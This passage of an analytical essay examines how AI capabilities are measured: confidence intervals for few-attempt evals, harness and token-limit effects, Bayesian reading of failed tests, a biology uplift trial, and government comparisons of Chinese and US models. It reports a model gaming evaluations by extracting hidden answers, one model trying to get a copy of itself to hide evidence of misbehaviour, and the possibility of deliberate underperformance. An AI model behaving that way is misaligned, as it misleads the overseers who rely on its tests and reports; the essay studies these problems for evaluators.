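Garbarino's estimate of "weeks" is harder to reconcile with later estimates. Sullivan still put the lead at about six months in October, and in November Tom's Hardware reported that limits on chips and distillation could widen it to as much as nine months. Garbarino may have had classified information about unreleased Chinese models, but he attributed his claim to roundtables, briefings and hearings with industry leaders. His claim would have been easier to assess if he had named the US model that China was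 about to match and said whether he meant a Chinese model that anyone could test.

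## What does testing a system directly establish?

An assessor who can run a system no longer has to infer its abilities from chips, spending or leaks. But a test result only shows what one version of the system did on certain tasks, with certain tools, in a limited number of attempts. Judging capability from that result requires further assumptions, which can add more uncertainty than the small number of attempts does.

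A success is usually strong evidence that the system has the capability. A failure is weaker evidence that the system lacks it, because the system might have succeeded with better tools, more computing power or more attempts. A failure is more informative when the test was likely to reveal the capability if the system had it.

### Ten attempts at one attack

In its first test on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10, which is compatible with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. Both ranges are exact 95 per cent intervals.

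If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The ends of the interval are the rates at which that result would start to be surprising. At a true rate of 7 per cent, the model would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and at 65 per cent it would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

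The newer version had six successes to the older version's three, but this difference could be chance. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes would be split at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial simulation, provides better evidence of improvement, because only the newer version completed it.

Ten failures in a row would not show that a model cannot succeed. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible after ten failures (the one-sided 95 per cent bound):

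*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

An assessor who has seen the model fail all ten runs can say that it probably succeeds less than about a quarter of the time in this set-up. After 30 straight failures the limit falls to about 10 per cent, and after 300 to about 1 per cent. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy costs $168, and 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000.

The same reasoning applies to perfect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is compatible with a true rate as low as 78 per cent.

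Many researchers calculate error bars with a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works badly for small samples. If a model fails all ten attempts, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0 per cent, even though ten failures don't prove that it always fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true rates to compare different intervals. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The exact method tends to give intervals that are too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is about 11 to 60 per cent for 3 successes in 10 attempts. The choice between the exact and Wilson methods matters much less here than the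 small number of attempts.

Recording partial progress gets more information out of the same runs. Claude Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts at The Last Ones and never finished it, but AISI reports that it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. If AISI had published only the number of complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have looked no better than a model that always failed at the first step.

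### More attempts or more tasks?

More attempts by Mythos Preview at The Last Ones would narrow the confidence interval for its performance on that simulation, but would not show how it does on other company networks.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. A model's results vary between attempts at the same task, and its true success rate varies between tasks. If an assessor chooses *M* tasks at random from a larger population and tries each *N* times, the variance of the average score is:

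(variance between tasks + variance within a task / *N*) / *M*

More attempts shrink only the second term, whereas more tasks shrink both.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the model's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent on each task. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average variance within a task is 1/6. With 20 tasks, the formula gives these standard errors for the average score:

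- One attempt at each task: 11.2 percentage points
- Ten attempts at each task: 7.1 points
- Unlimited attempts at each task: 6.5 points

If an assessor made ten attempts at each of 20 tasks and the correct standard error was 7 points, treating the 200 attempts as separate results would halve it to 3.5 points. The smaller figure would be right only for 200 different tasks with one attempt at each.

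*Agents* and other models vary between runs, but *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repeating a real coding test could narrow the intervals by at most 23 per cent, and by 14 per cent for the median model. The paper recommends starting with two or three runs of each problem, which is enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the choice of problems.

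Different tasks may also resemble each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. The same correction nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, but raised it by only a tenth on another reading test. The size of the correction therefore cannot be worked out from the number of related questions alone.

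*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The estimate of accuracy on all similar questions has wider error bars because the test includes only some of them. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed set but not across all similar questions. A company choosing a model for work like the test needs to know whether the models differ across all similar questions.

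An important estimate may rest on only a few tasks. Only six of AISI's shorter cyber tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Even if the six were a random sample of long cyber tasks, the model could still fail on up to 39 per cent of such tasks (again the one-sided 95 per cent bound). They are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is greater. AISI acknowledges that a bigger set could include long tasks that are harder or easier for AI models.

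Testing on more tasks would not remove every error either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses results from nine benchmarks, points out that adding tasks averages out differences between tasks, but not differences caused by the software that runs the model. An assessor has to test the model with more than one kind of software to reduce those.

### Is GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon 11 hours or 270?

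Scoring rules can matter more than the number of attempts or tasks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same software. In some attempts the model exploited flaws in the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

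METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures could understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as successes could overstate its ability, since copying an answer does not require the skill the task was meant to measure. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

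The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. An assessor who published only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would give a correct interval for one scoring rule but leave out the largest source of uncertainty. By comparison, METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes (75 to 350 minutes).

METR does not consider any of the three time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not come from the time-horizon test. On its own, the test supports the more limited claim that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete some software tasks that take people several hours, even when cheating counts as failure.

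The cheating attempts also show that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment. Someone assessing its cyber abilities would want to know this, whatever they decide about the time horizon.

### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tests models with a *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

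The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

The two best scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for almost all of the gap. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

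OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 per cent on the public version of the games with the official harness, and 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and later the oldest moves too, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra have since confirmed that such settings can make a large difference.

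Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is the better measure of what Astra can do, because customers can use those features too. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, unless the rival is also tested with its own developer's features.

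News reports often compared scores from different harnesses. They widely repeated that Astra scored 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

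Neither score shows that Astra can handle open-ended problems in the real world, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that its result makes Astra an artificial general intelligence.

### Why a failure shows less than a success

If a model completes an attack in a test, the result establishes that it can complete that attack in that set-up, provided the assessor has checked that the model did not cheat, had not seen the answer in training and did not benefit from a fault in the test. One success in a hundred attempts is enough to establish the capability, but not to establish that the model is reliable.

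A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the elicitation was poor. Developers' findings that a model has "not reached" a threshold rest largely on such failures, so they depend on how well the developer ruled out poor elicitation.

In its short cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt as well. The model and the task were the same both times, so this is an unusually clear case of failures caused by a token limit.

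AISI acknowledges that scores under the limit understate what models can do. It keeps the limit because, without it, newer models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The score is therefore better for measuring progress than for judging what a determined attacker could achieve.

Mythos Preview's later success on Cooling Tower shows less about elicitation, because AISI was testing a newer version of the model by then. The April version might have failed even with better tools. But the success shows that a negative result may stop applying within weeks, even if the model's name has not changed.

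Testers cannot try every prompt and tool, so they must decide when to stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* that they match the effort to what relevant attackers could realistically do with their resources. Testing what a lone amateur could do with a model might need only common tools, while testing what a government could do would need much more. The Forum also advises developers to use versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, and to allow for people finding better techniques after the model is released.

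This is sensible, but it makes the conclusion drawn from a failed test depend on a judgement about attackers as well as a measurement of the model. If the developer underestimates how hard attackers will try, a technically sound test will still lead to the wrong conclusion.

### How far should a failed test lower the estimate?

A failed test lowers an estimate in the same way as finding no sign of a capability in a secret model, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The assessor needs the probability that the model has the capability before the test, *p*, and the probability that the test would detect the capability if the model had it, *d*. If a model without the capability never passes, the probability that a model has it despite failing is:

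*p* × (1 − *d*) / (*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*))

Suppose that *p* is 30 per cent. If the test detects the capability 70 per cent of the time, a failure leaves a probability of 11 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.09 / 0.79 = 0.11

With a test that detects it 95 per cent of the time, the same failure leaves only 2 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) = 0.015 / 0.715 = 0.02

The first result might still justify precautions against a very dangerous capability. Two assessors can agree that a model failed but reach different conclusions because one trusts the test more.

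The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An assessor who began at 70 per cent would still put the probability at 41 per cent after the model failed the weaker test.

The number of attempts affects *d*. Suppose the capability in question is succeeding on 5 per cent of attempts, which might be enough for a patient attacker. A model with this capability would fail ten attempts in a row about 60 per cent of the time, so ten attempts have only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting the capability. Ten failures would reduce the estimated probability that the model has the capability from 30 per cent to about 20 per cent, and fifty failures would reduce it to about 3 per cent.

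That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If every attempt uses the same inadequate harness, the model may fail fifty times for the same reason, and the assessor will learn little more than from the first few failures. The same is true of different tests that share a weakness. If the model fails two independent tests that each detect the capability 70 per cent of the time, the estimate falls from 30 to about 4 per cent. If both tests always miss the capability under the same conditions, the second failure adds no information, and the estimate stays at the 11 per cent reached after the first.

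A pass raises the probability to 100 per cent only if false positives are impossible. If 10 per cent of models without the capability would pass the weaker test, perhaps by cheating or because they had seen the answers, a pass raises the estimate from 30 to 75 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.75

Assessors rarely know *d* precisely. They can estimate it roughly by running the test on models that certainly have the capability and counting how many pass. This works less well for a new kind of model, which may fail for reasons that did not affect the older ones.

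### Models that recognise tests or underperform

Evidence that models can recognise tests is not evidence that they hide their abilities, because a model that recognises a test might behave as usual or try harder.

In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". METR saw the model cheat, which made it look more capable. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use at the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

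METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had reported it, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been noticed and reported too. But METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR thinks an ordinary test before release cannot show which has happened, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

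The evidence about deliberate underperformance is more limited. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among the explanations developers should check when a model scores poorly, but gives no figures on how often it occurs. OpenAI's experiment with Astra showed that detection is unreliable, but did not show that the model underperforms spontaneously.

Even a small chance of underperformance can matter when a test is otherwise good. The test that detects a capability 95 per cent of the time would detect it only 85.5 per cent of the time if there were a 10 per cent chance that a model with the capability would hide it completely. The probability that a model has the capability after failing the test would then rise from 2 to about 6 per cent. Making the test harder or repeating it would not help much, since the remaining doubt comes mostly from the possibility that the model is hiding the capability.

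Assessors should still take failures into account. To hide a capability by failing deliberately, a model would have to fail on every relevant test and in ordinary use, where people are trying to get good work out of it. Consistently weak results from different testers and from customers are therefore better evidence that a model lacks the capability than a single low score is, provided the model could not easily treat all those situations as tests.

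### A biology trial with 153 novices

For some dangerous capabilities, assessors can run only a safer substitute for the test they need. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind, which took place in a laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and they had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that represented parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

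The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had no safety classifiers, the filters that can block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome. Four participants in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

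The trial provides no evidence that AI helped novices complete the whole sequence, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. The interval includes both a large reduction in the success rate and more than a doubling of it. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the two groups' rates would have been almost identical.

The trial turned out to be too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By Bayes' rule, someone who had given such an effect a 30 per cent probability should lower it only to about 22 per cent after a non-significant result, assuming the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate.

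Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is weaker because it leaves out 25 people, and the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

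Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The model uses the tasks that many people completed to improve the estimates for the others. For the core sequence, it gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw figure is 0.79. The estimate rose above 1 because the model assumes that AI has related effects on different tasks, and participants with AI did better on most of them. This assumption is plausible, but the researchers developed the analysis after the trial, so its result deserves less weight than one they had planned to report.

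They also estimated the effect on a "typical" task of this kind, and the often quoted figure of 1.4 comes from that estimate. That estimate's interval happens to have the same upper end, 2.62, as the interval for the main outcome, but the two intervals are for different quantities.

| Result | Conclusion it permits | Conclusion it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | The trial did not show that AI helped novices complete the core sequence | AI gave no help |
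| Statistical model, core sequence: ratio 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | Some benefit is more likely than not (78% probability) | AI raised the completion rate by a third |
| Statistical model, "typical" task: ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Some benefit is likely (86% probability), and more than a 2.6-fold increase is unlikely | AI would increase the chance of making a dangerous virus 1.4 times |

The last row depends on how closely the trial resembled the dangerous activity. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. Frontier Model Forum, which helped to fund the trial, says that such studies generally remove some of the obstacles a real attacker would face by providing a laboratory and a clear goal.

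Other features of the trial could make it understate the danger. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to the models never uploaded an image to them. People with more experience of biology or AI might have got more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

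The models are also well over a year old. Most were available when the trial began in June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of the eight-week trial. Even the conclusion that a 2.6-fold increase is unlikely applies only to those models, used by novices on tasks like these. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, the trial shows how to measure the effect and how many participants a new study would need, but its ratios are of little use for estimating the size of the effect.

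## Does being able to test a system change how the judgement should be stated?

An assessor who can test a system can state as fact some things that would otherwise be estimates. If a model completed an attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the assessor does not need to write that it can "probably" complete that attack. But readers usually want to know about something other than the test, such as what a criminal group could do with the model. Any answer to that is still a judgement, so it needs a likelihood and an account of how good the evidence is. It is safest to state the test result and the judgement separately.

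### Three views of what a test changes

One view is that tests replace estimates, so an assessor should publish only the results, with error margins. Anyone with the same model can repeat a test, and assessors should get similar scores even if they disagree about almost everything else. A probability also depends on the assessor's starting opinion, so readers might prefer to see only the score and draw their own conclusions.

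CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, comes close to this in practice. Its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gives scores, 95 per cent intervals and methods, but no probability words or confidence levels. CAISI does not argue that other assessors should do the same, and its conclusion that the model is about eight months behind the frontier goes beyond the scores.

Others treat a test as one more source of evidence, which can improve a judgement but cannot replace it. ICD 203, an ODNI directive, requires US intelligence analysts to explain likelihood and confidence for their major judgements, with no exception for technical data. It also says that they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". By that standard, an evaluator who publishes only a score has left out the judgement, which is the part that takes the most expertise.

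*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing AI risks with methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors combine test results with an analysis of how a harm could come about, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk. Because AI has so little history to go on, they choose a broad probability band, which may span a factor of ten, rather than give an exact probability.

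The remaining view is that a report should include both results and judgements, but state them separately. ICD 203 requires this separation, and tells analysts to explain what follows if an assumption proves wrong. PHIA (2025), which sets standards for British intelligence analysts, similarly asks them to distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. It also says a judgement should be testable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe.

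If the measurement and the judgement are stated separately, a reader can accept the measurement and reject the judgement. If a new version of the model comes out, the old result remains true of the old version, and only the judgement needs revising. Neither ODNI nor PHIA wrote its standard with AI tests in mind, but the same reasoning applies to those tests.

### The MiG-25 in Japan

Armed forces face a similar question when they get hold of a foreign weapon. On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew a MiG-25 interceptor to Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. Many Western analysts had inferred from the aircraft's speed records and photographs of its large wings that it was a largely titanium fighter that could outmanoeuvre American aircraft.

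Japanese and American specialists took the aircraft apart and ran its engines and radar on the ground before Japan returned it to the Soviet Union, about ten weeks after it arrived. They established that it was made mostly of steel, was heavy, had a short range and could not turn sharply. Its radar was very powerful but used vacuum tubes, and could not pick out low-flying aircraft against the ground. The Soviet Union had built it to fly fast and straight at high-altitude targets.

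How well the MiG-25 would do in a war was still a matter of judgement, because it depended on the pilots, the ground controllers and the number of aircraft available. The examination also could not show what the Soviet Union would change. Soviet engineers knew that the Americans had seen the radar, and later versions of the aircraft had a new radar that could detect low-flying targets.

The MiG-25's top speed depends on whether its owner is willing to lose the engines. Pilots had orders to stay below about Mach 2.8, but one MiG-25 reportedly reached Mach 3.2 over Sinai and wrecked its engines. Similarly, whether a model can complete an attack may depend on how much the attacker is willing to spend on computing.

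AI assessors have one big advantage over the specialists who examined the MiG-25 in Japan. They can copy a model's weights exactly and test the copies thousands of times without wearing them out, and other assessors can check the results. But a model's score depends on the prompts, tools and computing power that the assessor chooses, whereas the aircraft's steel is the same whoever examines it. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

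### How tests changed estimates of Chinese models

An open-weight model is the closest AI equivalent to a captured weapon because outsiders can test it directly, though its developer releases it freely. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI has consistently found that they trail the best American models. In November 2025, for example, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading US models.

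CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how much an independent test can change an estimate. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

There are good reasons to trust CAISI's figure more. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek selected which results to report. Two of CAISI's nine tests used non-public material. It also used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's score on one science test, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

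To combine the tests, CAISI gives each model a single ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and Opus 4.6 scored 999, give or take 27. The 199-point gap means that Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task are about three times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

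The error margins are too small for that gap to be chance, but they do not account for the choice of subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. It did much worse on abstract reasoning (46 per cent against 63) and on rewriting software in another programming language (44 against 60). CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, including mathematics, but someone who cared only about mathematics would find no lag behind Opus 4.6.

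Britain's AISI looked only at cyber capabilities. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The two ends of "4 to 7 months" come from different tests, so the range is not an error margin. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot carry out a long plan.

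The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how far the choice of tests matters for a single model.

| Who measured it | Tasks | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tests that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |

AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its cyber results. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. An earlier AISI report had used other organisations' data to estimate the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. AISI's own tests therefore hardly changed the range, but it could now explain which tasks produced each end.

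The two institutes then jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. They first published the results four days before the deadline the developer had set for releasing the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. On a separate test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best US models did so for 20 flaws on average.

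The institutes concluded from the single success on a simulated network that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has access to them. This goes a little beyond the result, but they list the differences from real networks beside the conclusion. They also call the assessment preliminary and explain that Kimi K3's overall cyber score has an unusually wide interval because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run and the score came from one test.

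### What do the three views disagree about?

Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is precise. If an assessor claims only that Kimi K3 completed a particular simulated attack once in ten attempts, the test result is enough to support the claim. If the claim is about what Kimi K3 could do under any set-up an attacker could achieve, the assessor also has to judge how much Kimi K3 would improve with better tools.

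Chinese AI models could help a lot with finding vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 comparison in which A Security, an Israeli company, ran each model inside the company's own system of four cooperating agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted flaws in every run. GLM 5.3 found 86 per cent per run, as did the best of the five closed models, which came from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

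Epoch AI reached a very different result for GLM 5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Both findings can be correct. A Security gave every model the same 100 leads to follow, so its test did not require a model to plan a whole attack. The test also did not include any Anthropic models, and each test network had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93 and 86 per cent is one flaw. The test is weak evidence that Chinese models have caught up, but it shows that a ranking can depend on the set-up.

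The tested model may also differ from the one people use. UK AISI / CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. The comparison therefore shows which models are more capable, but it doesn't show which would be more useful to a criminal today. An open model in use could also be more capable than the tested version, because anyone can train it further.

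Finally, people disagree about what readers will do with a bare score. Tom's Hardware reported what appears to be Epoch's cyber finding as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence", the kind of extension AISI warned against. It also reported that Chinese models had fallen slightly further behind on another index, partly because the index had changed its method. A reader who saw only the scores might have thought the models had changed.

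A written judgement beside the score could prevent some of these mistakes, though supporters of publishing results alone can fairly reply that readers misunderstand probability words too. Some readers will find neither enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be, nobody had a clear answer. Measuring the gap more exactly cannot settle a policy question if the people asking it have not decided what size of gap matters.

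### Confidence in a safety case

A developer can use a *safety case* to get from test results to a decision about releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work out how much confidence such an argument deserves. They applied an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to part of a hypothetical case for the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

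The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. One kind of step turns "something measured" into "something useful". In the example, the measurement is that no new type of cyber attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of losses in the week after its detection, and the useful claim is that no new type of attack using AI would either. The developer must add a claim that justifies this step, so that reviewers can challenge the justification separately from the data.

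Barrett and colleagues use "confidence" to mean a probability, whereas the intelligence agencies rate it as high, moderate or low. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20, so the confidence in the forecast is 95 per cent. The claim itself can also contain a probability. A developer could claim that there is no cyber risk, or only that the chance of losses above some amount is below some percentage. The more modest claim is easier to support and more informative.

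To calculate the overall confidence, experts give a probability to each basic claim and each linking assumption, then multiply them. The example has seven of these elements, which concern how quickly the developer would detect a new type of attack, revise its safety case and take the model offline. With made-up probabilities between 60 and 90 per cent, the result is only 17 per cent:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.17

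For an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each of the seven elements would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. In a case with 50 elements, each would need about 99.9 per cent. Experts can rarely be that sure of anything that depends on how people will behave in a crisis.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the elements are independent. If the experts give each of the seven elements a probability of 95 per cent, multiplying gives 70 per cent. A more cautious method adds up the seven 5 per cent chances of failure and subtracts the total from 100 per cent, which gives 65 per cent. But if the elements could only fail together, perhaps because one overworked team is responsible for all of them, the same seven judgements would give 95 per cent.

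The method also makes careful work look worse, since every assumption a developer writes down lowers the total. Barrett and colleagues agree with Assurance 2.0's inventors that the totals are useful for comparing versions of an argument but can't be trusted as probabilities that a system is safe. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such calculations negatively and one positively.

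The method's treatment of counter-arguments, or *defeaters*, is more convincing. A defeater can be evidence against a claim, a reason to doubt the supporting evidence, or a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim. For example, a successful drill might suggest that the developer would take a dangerous model offline within a day. Evidence that managers ignore the shutdown procedure under commercial pressure would be a defeater, because a drill does not put them under that pressure.

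Until someone resolves a defeater (an objection to a claim), the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the main one. High probabilities elsewhere in the argument cannot make up for this. If the objection is right, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Minor doubts can remain, but someone must explicitly assess and accept them. This is stricter than METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which METR could rate an objection "significant" and still agree with the conclusion.

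Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue for their own systems, so they want outside reviewers whose job is to find defeaters. They also had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, play different experts and estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. The copies put seven of the eight at between 62 and 73 per cent, and repeated runs produced similar figures. The method is therefore consistent, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

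For executives who decide whether to release a model, Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the level of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. Like the IPCC's grid, this would show when the evidence is good but experts disagree. The evaluator can add a signed statement that explains the judgement, what evidence would disprove it and which doubts they explored. Terms such as "unacceptable risk" need a definition, for example more than a stated chance of losing a stated sum.

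Barrett and colleagues also advise evaluators to say that a harm will happen 10 per cent of the time, rather than that it will be avoided 90 per cent of the time, because the positive version can encourage people to take risks. Giving both figures would be fairer, since an evaluator's job is to inform the decision, not to push it in one direction. They recommend testing the diagrams on the intended readers, but report no such trial themselves.

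### One judgement at four access levels

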